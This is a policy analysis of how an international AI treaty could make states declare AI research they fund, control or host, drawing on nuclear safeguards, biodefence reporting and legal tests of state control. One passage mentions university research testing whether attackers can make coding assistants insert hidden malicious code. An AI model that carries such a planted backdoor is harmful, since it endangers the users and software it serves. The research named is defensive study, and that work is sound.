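The INCITE figure is near the top of the usual range of 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora (ExecutiveGov, *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*). Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the British routes. These percentages overstate what the awards achieve in practice, since teams rarely spend a whole allocation on one run and their software may not reach 40% of top speed. The largest commercial runs have also passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than three times the size of the example.

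The result is similar for the government-supported computers in NAIRR. Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 list of them includes 1,360 H100-class chips. If all of those chips worked only on the example run, it would take about 22 months.

A university team with a typical allocation therefore cannot train a frontier model, although it can still discover a better training method. The national contests come much closer to providing enough computing time. Europe has a contest too, and in June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On JUPITER alone, the largest machine, 2.5% would be about 600 chips, or 5 million GPU hours over the year.

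### A $2 million grant in a $100 million programme

Many AI projects mix public and private money, so the treaty would also need a rule for partial public funding. For example, a company might spend $100 million a year on AI research, split evenly across 20 projects, and receive a $2 million government grant towards one of them, a $5 million study of how to make models reason more reliably.

| Rule | What the state must declare | Share of the programme |
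|---|---|---|
| Any funding: one public dollar brings in the whole programme | All 20 projects | 100% |
| Majority funding: the state must pay more than half | Nothing, since it pays 2% | 0% |
| Project level: the state declares each project it helps pay for | The reasoning study | 5% |

The company can easily escape the any-funding rule by giving back the $2 million. It would lose 2% of its budget and keep all 20 projects out of the first tier. The majority rule is open to abuse by the state, which could put $49 million into the programme and declare nothing.

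The project-level rule gives the most sensible result here and is closest to nuclear practice, but it doesn't settle how much of a project's cost the state must cover. The grant covers 40% of the reasoning study, so a rule requiring the state to fund most of each project would again produce no declaration. An AI treaty should probably follow the nuclear guidelines and set no minimum share. If drafters want to exempt very small awards, a fixed sum works better than a percentage, because $2 million is negligible for a large company but several years' income for many university laboratories.

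The rule also depends on what counts as a project. The IAEA lets states describe a whole programme instead. If the grant paid for a dataset that all 20 projects used, it would be hard to claim that the state had helped only one of them.

### The basic-research test in university laboratories

Much publicly funded AI research happens in universities, where the protocol's exclusion for basic research matters most. Under the IAEA's two-question test, a state declares a project only if the project has a direct application and that application relates to developing a listed process.

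Suppose an AI treaty's list covers new designs, training methods and training data for general-purpose AI models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several university projects to which the test could be applied.

| Project | Direct application? | Related to a listed process? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million images with text | Yes, on farms | No | Not declared |
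| The National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study what happens inside language models | Not at present | Possibly later | Not declared |
| KnotGym, a simulated world in which models learn to tie and untie knots | Yes, in training and testing models | Partly | Probably declared |

The test exempts the pest model, which is probably the largest training job of the three, and covers KnotGym, a game about knots. This is a little strange, but it follows from the list. The pest model applies AI to farming, much like the nuclear example of chemistry for hospital radioisotopes. KnotGym is a training environment, which developers use to improve general-purpose models.

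The Deep Inference Fabric shows where the exclusion is weakest. It qualifies as basic research today because its purpose is understanding. But if a team used it to find parts of a model that developers could remove, making the next model cheaper to train, both answers would be yes. A single new experiment could bring about that change without anyone outside the laboratory noticing. Because AI findings can come into use within weeks, a yearly judgement about a project's purpose may be out of date before the treaty body reads it.

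Safety research, which the nuclear guidelines count as part of developing a process, would also cause arguments. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether attackers could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. If the defence against such attacks is a better training method, the same logic would require a declaration, and some safety researchers would resent the paperwork. A short form would probably keep their goodwill better than a special exemption, which developers could also use for capability research.

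### How many grants a broad rule would catch

Without a list or an exclusion, "AI research" could mean any project with an AI component, and NAIRR requires its projects to have one. Dahan and colleagues' sample request for teaching even includes an undergraduate course whose students use 3,000 GPU hours for their final projects.

American civilian agencies have recently reported spending about $3 billion a year on AI research. If the average project costs $250,000 a year, about 12,000 are running at any time. This estimate is rough, because either dollar figure could be off by a good deal and the $3 billion includes some spending that isn't on grants. The American nuclear declaration of 2009 had 128 first-tier entries, so 12,000 is more than 90 times as many. At the same length per entry, the AI declaration would run to nearly 14,000 pages.

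Few inspectors would read a declaration that long, and a government could hide an important project in the middle of it under a dull title. Honest officials would make it longer still, since they risk more by leaving something out than by putting too much in. The American nuclear declaration, which listed a training course for foreign regulators, suggests that they would include too much.

The two-question test would cut the number of projects to about 1,200 if one in ten passed both questions, though that share is only a guess. A compute floor would cut the number further. With a floor of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 70,000 H100 hours, the British open-access call could produce at most 115 declarations, since it has 8 million GPU hours to give out.

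A computing floor for declarations would miss important research that uses little computing. DigitalToday reported that the South Korean start-up Trillion Labs used 80 state-provided H200 chips to build a language model that processes whole sentences at once instead of word by word. The treaty should cover tests of new model designs like this one, yet 80 H200 chips could run for about five weeks before reaching the floor. It would be better to have no floor for a short list of subjects, such as new model designs and training methods, and to let states report everything else above the floor in a single table.

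Much of the information for such a table already exists. INCITE publishes each project's title, researchers, machine, hours and a summary. Many entries in the confidential nuclear declaration contained less information than that.

### The precedent of hazardous biology

The United States has long used research funding to regulate risky work in the life sciences, and its rules show that much depends on which obligations come with the funding.

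In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework that required extra review, project by project, of certain experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. The requirement applied only if the department was considering funding the experiments. Few projects went through that review.

Rules that apply to a whole institution cover more research. Under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines for research on altered genetic material, an institution that receives any NIH money for such research must follow the rules in all its work of this kind, whoever pays for it. A 2014 policy on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins similarly covered experiments with those agents that the government had not funded, if the institution received federal money for life-sciences research.

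This resembles the any-funding rule in the hypothetical, and it works better in biology than it would in commercial AI. A medical school can hardly do without NIH money, so it accepts the conditions, whereas a company with a $100 million programme can give up a $2 million grant to avoid them.

Neither approach covers a laboratory that takes no federal money. In 2017 it emerged that scientists at the University of Alberta had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, with funding from Tonix, an American drug company. The American funding policies did not apply, although critics argued that the same methods could help someone recreate smallpox. The United States has some rules that apply regardless of funding, notably the requirement to register laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens, but those are based on legislation.

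President Trump tried to narrow the gap with an executive order on 5 May 2025. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers some experiments that make pathogens more harmful, and required a new oversight policy within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. Trump also ordered officials to produce a strategy within 180 days for governing such research done without federal funding, and to draft proposals to Congress where the government lacked the authority to do so. The government missed the September 2025 deadline for the new oversight policy.

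The order shows the strength and the limit of funding as a tool. In June 2025, NIH told its grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of the month. It could do this at once because it was paying them. The White House first had to work out what powers it had over everyone else. The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul reintroduced in 2025, would create an independent board with power over federal funding for high-risk research. This would tighten control of public money but would not close the gap for privately funded research.

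### Moving the money and splitting the project

Some evasion of declaration requirements would involve no lying. In 2022, scientists at Boston University reported combining the Omicron variant's spike protein with an earlier strain of the coronavirus. Officials at the federal agency that supported the laboratory said they had not known about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment and that the federal grants had only helped develop the tools.

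An AI laboratory could split its costs, using public money for the dataset and private money for the training run. A treaty could treat both as a single project when they share staff, code and a goal. The nuclear guidelines offer some support for this, since under them states are asked to report relevant components of a larger project even if other components fall under different rules. The principle needs a limit, though, because almost all AI research builds on something a government once paid for.

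A laboratory could also split up its computing time. The British open-access call does not limit how many applications one organisation can make. A laboratory could divide an award of 1.4 million GPU hours into 28 awards of 50,000, each below a floor of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Counting together everything an organisation receives for related work over 12 months would deal with this. Officials already have some of the records, since the British form includes a question about applicants' history of subsidies.

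A project could also avoid declaration through timing, since a grant might end in March and the training run it prepared might start in April. A treaty could extend the duty to declare for, say, two years after the last payment, for work that continues the same project. That is longer than the nuclear rules require, but AI projects move faster from preparation to result.

A government might instead send the money through a foundation or a cloud company, or buy shares in the developer rather than give it a grant. Buying shares raises the question of whether the government controls the developer. The wording "directly or indirectly funded" would cover money sent through intermediaries. It would also cover the South Korean arrangement, in which the state pays for chips that private cloud companies run. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes an order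 of 13,000 chips spread across three such companies.

A company can avoid declaring its research by no longer taking public money, which is the most innocent form of avoidance and the hardest to prevent. The state would then lose sight of the research, and universities might lose a partner. This is the best practical argument for a project-level rule, under which a company that accepts a grant has to declare only the work the grant supports.

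## National laboratories and defence programmes

A national laboratory cannot keep its research out of the first tier by refusing public money, as a company can, because the state owns the laboratory, pays for most of its work and decides what its staff work on. The same is true of a defence ministry's own research. These are the clearest cases of state-linked research, and also the projects that governments most want to keep secret.

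### AI at the American laboratories

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors, often universities or non-profit companies, to run all but one. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work mainly on nuclear weapons.

Much of the laboratories' AI work now belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

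Companies have an unusually large part in the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the first round of funding, worth $293 million. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the winning teams. In October, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

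That is about eight times the value of the first funding round, and it goes from the companies to the state. Under the state-link test, a laboratory project that runs on donated credits is still a state project, because a public programme chose it and public employees or contractors carry it out. But OpenAI's gift doesn't make the company's own research state-linked, since the government pays for none of it.

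Chip companies are also helping to build the laboratories' new computers. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos is to get two more from the manufacturer HPE, one for classified weapons work and one for open science.

These machines are far larger than any public computing allocation a university team can get. If all of Solstice's chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could complete the example run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four days, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two weeks. The state would then be able to train a frontier-size model on its own machines.

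The laboratories also work directly with frontier developers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, built a small model that classifies questions about nuclear science as harmless or worrying. In early tests, it was right 96% of the time.

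### Which projects a state would declare

Almost all of this work passes the state-link test, so whether a project must be declared depends on the treaty's list of subjects. The table uses the list assumed earlier, which covers new designs, training methods and training data for general-purpose AI models. The first three projects come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which announces 12 awards worth $159 million.

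| Project | Link to the state | On the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of a fusion device, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Funding | No, it uses AI to run a fusion machine | Not declared |
| A database of RNA structures, five times larger than before, for training biology models, led by the University of California San Diego | Funding | Only if the list includes specialised biology models | Probably not declared |
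| A shared AI platform that designs and runs particle accelerators, led by Lawrence Berkeley | Funding, control and site | Only if the team develops new methods for AI agents in general | Probably not declared |
| The Transformational AI Models Consortium, in which laboratories build AI models from scientific data | Funding, control and site | Yes, if the models have general uses | Probably declared |
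| OpenAI's models on Venado | Site | No, the laboratory uses finished models | Not declared |
| The NNSA's classifier, built with Anthropic | Joint work with a state body | Yes, if safety methods count | Declared, unless the state excludes it |
| A company training its own language model on a laboratory's computer (hypothetical) | Site | Yes | Declared |

Most Genesis projects would be excluded because they apply AI to another science. This is the right result for a treaty about frontier AI research, but it depends on projects being described honestly. The department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence" throughout its announcement, even for a project on geothermal reservoirs, so a treaty body could learn little from a project's title.

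The last row depends on site alone. American officials applied this test to nuclear research when they declared projects whose only stated link to the government was that a government laboratory did the work, some of which were entirely computing. The test is harder to apply to AI, because the chips can be at Argonne while the researchers are in California. A treaty could count a project if either its chips or its staff are at a state laboratory. But under that rule, a bank that rents time on LUMI, the Finnish public supercomputer, would have to explain its work to a ministry with no interest in it. It would make sense to exempt ordinary paid rental, where the operator neither selects the project nor takes part in it.

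Declarations would also need a definition of a government site. The US Department of Commerce's nuclear reporting rules include sites that contractors run for an agency, so nearly all the national laboratories qualify. The rules exclude land or buildings that an agency owns but leases to a private body, if the tenant may decide independently how to use them.

That exception could matter considerably for AI. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and the Idaho laboratory, as places for private companies to build AI data centres. A developer that trained its next model there, on its own chips and under an ordinary lease, would be a tenant, and its research would stay private. If the same developer got time on Solstice in return for helping to pay for it, the status of its research would be less clear, because it would be using a laboratory's machine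 under a laboratory's rules. The drafters of an AI treaty should settle this in the text rather than leave it to the lawyers who write the leases.

### Defence contracts and military models

Defence ministries buy a lot of AI without doing much research on it. The Pentagon runs a portal where its staff can use commercial chatbots, and it added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This is deployment, meaning the use of existing models, whereas the state-link test concerns research.

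The contracts with developers are harder to classify. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Connecting a finished model to planning software is deployment, even if the work is difficult and the contract calls it development. Training a new version of the model for the military is research that the company does on the state's behalf.

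A military request can change whether the treaty's list covers a contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A developer can sometimes meet such a request by changing the model's instructions or removing a filter. But if it has to retrain the model, the list would cover the work.

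A treaty could require states to declare whether anyone changed a model's parameters for the defence ministry. This is easier to establish than whether something counts as "research", since training leaves records of data and computing time. The criterion would also cover most of what people loosely call updates. In the case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, and that Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one.

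Some armed forces also make their own models. Three publicly known examples are fairly modest:

- The American Air Force's research laboratory launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024, but built it on models that others had trained. A treaty would treat this mostly as deployment.
- Researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted one of Meta's open models, with 13 billion parameters, into an intelligence assistant called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in 2024 that they had used about 100,000 military dialogue records.
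- Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence service, built a language model from Arabic text that included intercepted conversations. The Guardian and its partners reported in 2025 that the unit had aimed for about 100 billion words.

The Israeli model shows a weakness in using a compute floor. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. One hundred billion words is roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, so even a model with 70 billion parameters would need only about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, half the floor of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP considered earlier. Under such a floor, a state could leave out a military model trained on intercepted conversations, although it would still have to declare any new training method behind it.

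Such models are probably a long way behind the best commercial ones. France is going further by combining a classified AI supercomputer for its armed forces with an agreement to use models from Mistral, the leading French developer. If the defence ministry paid Mistral to train models on that computer, both the funding and the site would link the research to the state, and France would almost certainly want to withhold it.

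### A large customer without control

Large defence contracts do not necessarily give the state control over a developer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a major customer may have little say. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) nevertheless describes the Pentagon's relationship with four frontier developers as intimate.

Anthropic began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, and from March 2025 offered them dedicated models called Claude Gov. Its contract barred the military from using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

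On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

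The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and in a case about that action, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

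Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The California ruling remained in force after the September decision.

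For the state-link test, the undisputed facts of the case matter more than who wins it. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and its strongest means of pressure was to stop buying. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even so, the Pentagon could not get two sentences of the company's usage policy changed, let alone direct its research.

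Anthropic had no control over the military's use of its models either. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The military controlled that use, and Anthropic controlled the research. A treaty should therefore not infer government control from the size of a contract, although the case would be different for a developer that depended on a single ministry for its income. The legal tests of control need separate treatment.

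The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the best argument that a government perhaps already controls its companies, since it can compel them to work for it. That seems too broad, because many governments have emergency powers over all their industries. Using the power is different from having it. An order to hand over an existing model would still concern deployment, but an order to train a version without restrictions would put that project in the first tier.

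In early March, during the dispute, the NNSA told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Because it funded this work, it could stop it at once, and could also have described it to a treaty body.

### How the exclusions work

Under the model Additional Protocol, a country without nuclear weapons has to declare research even when it is secret, but can ask for managed access to limit what inspectors see. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons negotiated their own versions, two of which protect defence work in different ways.

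#### The American exclusion

Article 1.b of the American protocol gives the United States a national-security exclusion, which works in four steps:

1. An agency or company reports a site or project that appears to fall under the protocol.
2. Every department with a security interest in it examines the entry.
3. If the government determines that declaring it would give the IAEA access to "activities of direct national security significance", or to related places or information, it leaves the entry out.
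4. For places that stay on the list, officials can still use managed access to shield such activities during a visit.

The President must also certify to Congress that inspections will not compromise secrets, as Obama (2009) did for the first declaration. The third step is the important one because the government alone makes the determination. The IAEA has no procedure for challenging it and does not learn how many entries the government removed.

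Excluding activities of direct national security significance is tolerable in the nuclear case, since the United States is known to have nuclear weapons and the IAEA isn't trying to find out whether it does. The exclusion would work badly for AI. Reactor fuel and warhead projects are separate, often at different sites, but a single AI model can help a hospital write letters and help an intelligence agency find weaknesses in an enemy's software. The California court cited reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had both begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials could argue in good faith that nearly every frontier training run has direct national security significance, which would leave very little in the declaration.

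#### The British limit

The British protocol was signed in 2018 and has been in force since the end of 2020. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2018) reproduces the four links to the state, but the duty applies only when British scientists do the research for or with a country without nuclear weapons, or when the work matters to such a country in some other way. The second tier has a similar limit. Britain's ten-year plans need cover only the civil fuel cycle.

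For example, Britain would declare a government-funded study of reprocessing carried out with Germany. It could leave out the same study if British scientists did it alone, for British use, and the results had no bearing on a country without nuclear weapons. This reasoning is sound for its purpose, because the IAEA knows that Britain has nuclear weapons and wants British information mainly to help it detect secret work in countries that have promised not to build them.

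A similar clause in an AI treaty would exempt the leading AI states, whose domestic work other governments would most want to know about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a far stricter treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and restrict some research. They argue that every party will want assurance that the others have no secret projects to advance AI capabilities. Each government would most fear the projects its rival had the strongest reason to exclude, so an exclusion on the American or British pattern would defeat the purpose of their treaty. It would also weaken a treaty that only required declarations, though by less.

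#### The European carve-outs

The two main European agreements on AI also leave out defence, though neither is about declaring research. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of whether a ministry or a company does the work. The Act covers systems with both civilian and military uses, as well as military systems later put to civilian use.

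The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in the same year. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Both agreements exempt most research on systems not yet in use, so a military laboratory's unfinished model would be exempt both as defence work and as research.

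The word "exclusively" is the most useful part of these texts for an AI treaty. If a government could withhold only research with no civilian purpose, it would have to declare the training of a general-purpose model that it also meant to sell or to use in hospitals. It could still withhold later work adapting that model to missile defence, for example. Governments would object that even the existence of some projects is secret. Current practice in biological research partly answers this objection, since many governments already report their defence work in that field.

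### The yearly reports on biodefence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows research on defending against them. Weapons work and defensive research can look alike from outside, because a scientist who wants to test a vaccine may need to grow the pathogen. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly reports, which they call confidence-building measures, and in 1991 they added a form on biodefence programmes. Governments submit reports by 15 April for the previous calendar year.

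The form first asks whether the state has any biodefence research programme on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. A government that answers yes then has to provide, for each programme:

- its objectives and main research activities
- the total funding and where the money comes from
- whether companies, universities or other non-defence institutions do any of the work under contract, and if so what share of the funds they receive and what they study
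- a diagram of the organisation, including the participating facilities

A separate form covers each facility, government or private, that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme. It records the address, the laboratory floor area at each level of biological containment, and the numbers of military, civilian and contractor staff. It also records whether the defence ministry pays for the work, how much money goes to research, development and testing, and what the staff published in the past year.

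The questions transfer to AI quite easily. Chips could replace floor area, and training compute could replace the list of microbes. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards show how little the main form would reveal. The objective was to adapt commercial models to national security work, and the funding was up to $800 million from the defence budget, nearly all of it for four companies. Newspapers reported all of this at the time. Since defence would be a small part of each company's business, the companies would not need their own facility forms.

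The reports have two serious weaknesses. First, many governments do not submit them, because reporting is a political commitment and there is no penalty for skipping it. In a typical year in the early 2010s, about 70 of some 165 members reported, or roughly 40%. By 2023 a little over 100 of about 185 did, which is more than half. Second, members can choose whether the public may see their reports, and many keep them restricted, although the United States has published its own since 2010.

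The other weakness is that nobody checks the reports. The Soviet Union submitted them from 1987 while it ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The United States also left out work that it considered defensive and legal. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs, to study the threat.

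So the form is good evidence that governments will describe some defence research to one another, but not that they will describe the most sensitive part. An AI treaty could improve on it by requiring totals for whatever a state withholds: the number of projects, their combined cost and the compute they used. If governments let inspectors count chips at closed sites, the inspectors could check the compute total against the number of chips. Suppose a government reported 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of withheld training in a year, and inspectors knew that a military site had 100,000 Blackwell chips. The reported training would account for about 15 hours of those chips' time.

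## AI companies the state owns, directs or licenses

The Additional Protocol defines neither "funded" nor "controlled". The lack of a definition of "controlled" matters little for a national laboratory but a great deal for a company in which a government holds some of the shares or can appoint a director. China and the Gulf states have several AI developers like this, and foreign governments own small stakes in American ones.

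The IAEA guidelines don't specify how much of a company a government must own, or which decisions it must be able to make, to count as controlling the company. Lawyers have worked on the same problem, mainly to decide when a state is responsible for a company's wrongdoing and when cheap loans or materials from a company are a state subsidy. The drafters of an AI treaty could borrow one of these tests or look only at the size of the state's shareholding.

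### Three tests of control

Counting shares is the easiest method. Under this test, a state controls a company if it owns more than half of it, which officials can usually check in a register. The US Department of Commerce has leaned toward this test in disputes about Chinese subsidies. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the department applied a "rebuttable presumption" that majority ownership was enough, according to the summary of the WTO's *United States – Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China*. Under such a presumption, the company counts as part of the state unless someone produces evidence of its independence.

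The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set a much stricter test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a guide from the Berne Union, an association of export credit insurers, treats them as authoritative. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group was acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct in dispute.

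In the leading case, decided in 1986, the International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels in Nicaragua, and general influence over them, did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". Money and equipment alone do not meet this test, but they do if the state also helps to plan and supervise. That tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied, and the International Court kept to its own test in 2007.

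The commission also presumes that a state-owned company is separate from the state. In one claim against Iran, a state oil company had seized private property, but Iran was not held responsible because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to order the seizure. Tribunals have decided differently where a government used its shares to bring about a particular result.

WTO rules on subsidies cover help from a government or a "public body", which the WTO's Appellate Body defined in 2011 as an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011), a blog post, quotes this definition and the point that ownership does not always lead to control. In the same case, the Appellate Body accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, partly because Chinese law required them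 to lend in line with industrial policy. It rejected the same finding for state-owned suppliers of steel and rubber because American officials had based it mainly on ownership.

This test applies to the organisation as a whole. In a 2019 ruling reproduced by Third World Network, the Appellate Body held that once an entity is a public body, all its relevant conduct is attributable to the state. Investigators do not have to connect each act to a government function, whereas under Article 8 they would have to examine each act.

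The public-body test is weak because it is vague. One judge dissented in the WTO Appellate Body (2019) report, arguing that clearer criteria were "both necessary and warranted". The US Trade Representative (USTR) has quoted the same dissent on the "continuing lack of clarity", though the United States had lost several of these arguments and was hardly neutral. Still, eight years of litigation over the term "public body" count against a test that officials would have to apply every year.

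### The tests applied to six developers

The choice between these tests has practical consequences, as six real developers show:

- China Telecom is a listed company, and its state-owned parent holds about 64% of the shares. In 2024 its AI institute announced that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on Chinese-made chips.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit institute, founded in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city government.
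- Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities have bought minority stakes.
- ByteDance, the founder of TikTok, trains the Doubao models. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of its main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of that subsidiary's three directors. A small stake with such rights is called a special management share, or golden share.
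- The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi belongs to a government research council and develops the Falcon models.
- Anthropic is an American company. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, which invests the state's savings, helped lead its $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

| Developer | Majority ownership | Article 8 | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | Yes | Only for projects the government directed | Arguable, and all its research would count |
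| Beijing Academy | No answer, because it has no shareholders | Only for projects the government directed | Arguable |
| Zhipu AI | No | No, without evidence of direction | Probably not |
| ByteDance | No | No, without evidence of direction | Probably not |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes, in substance | Probably, if it is needed at all | Probably |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |

The tests' results differ most for China Telecom. Under majority ownership, China would declare all of the company's relevant AI research. Under Article 8, it would declare only the projects the government directed, and outsiders would have to prove that direction. In February 2024 the commission that supervises China's largest state enterprises urged them to speed up their AI work. This is a kind of instruction, but it is probably too general to make any one training run an act of the state.

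The Beijing Academy has no shares, so a treaty could judge state control by who appoints its leaders. Funding and assignment matter more here, because a project that a ministry pays for or assigns is state-linked whether or not the ministry controls the institute.

The size of a shareholding can be a misleading measure of influence. At ByteDance, 1% of the shares came with one of three board seats, and a special management share can give its holder a say that a fund with 10% would not have. In China, though, these shares have mostly been used to regulate online content, and a director's power to object to a news feed does not by itself give control over research into training methods. A treaty should therefore count the holder as controlling research only if the share covers decisions about research budgets, the choice of projects or the release of models.

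The Abu Dhabi case is easier. In the Berne Union guide, two articles apply before Article 8. One covers organs of the state, and the other covers bodies that exercise governmental authority. An organ's conduct always counts as the state's, even when its officials exceed their powers. South Korea explained that a few institute scientists had enriched uranium on their own initiative, but under this rule that would not make the work private. The Abu Dhabi institute's research is also large enough to matter. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to some 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about an eighth of the example training run.

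Article 8 seems the wrong model for a declaration. Its threshold for control is high because a state that meets it may have to answer for a militia's killings, whereas a declaration only describes a project. Even within the law of state responsibility, lawyers have suggested that the threshold may vary by subject. Lexology, a legal publisher, reports that investment tribunals often look at ownership, financing and managerial influence, and that the tribunal in *Bayindir v Pakistan* thought investment cases might require less control than cases of armed intervention. A later tribunal, in *Oschadbank v Russia*, noted this possibility but decided its case on orthodox grounds.

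A better rule would start from the American presumption and require a state to declare the research of any developer in which it holds a majority, or whose leadership it can appoint, unless it could show that it had no say over the research. A smaller stake would count only if it came with rights over research decisions. China's central government owns more than 51,000 enterprises, so the rule would need to be limited to those that train models or study how to train them.

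### Sovereign funds as shareholders

Buying shares can also be a way of funding research, which none of these tests addresses. In March 2025, funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest about 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu, roughly four-fifths of what the company spent on research in 2024. If the cities had given Zhipu the same sum as a grant, it would clearly have counted as state funding for research.

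But counting every share purchase as funding would be absurd. Singapore would have to declare Anthropic's research because GIC bought shares in the company's February 2026 round and the first tier covers research "anywhere". That round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so GIC would own less than 8% even if it had bought the whole round. Singapore probably knows little more about the research than other shareholders do, and the American government would probably not want it to report what it does know.

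A state-linked investor can buy shares in an AI company without funding its research. In 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought nearly $500 million of Anthropic's shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's creditors.

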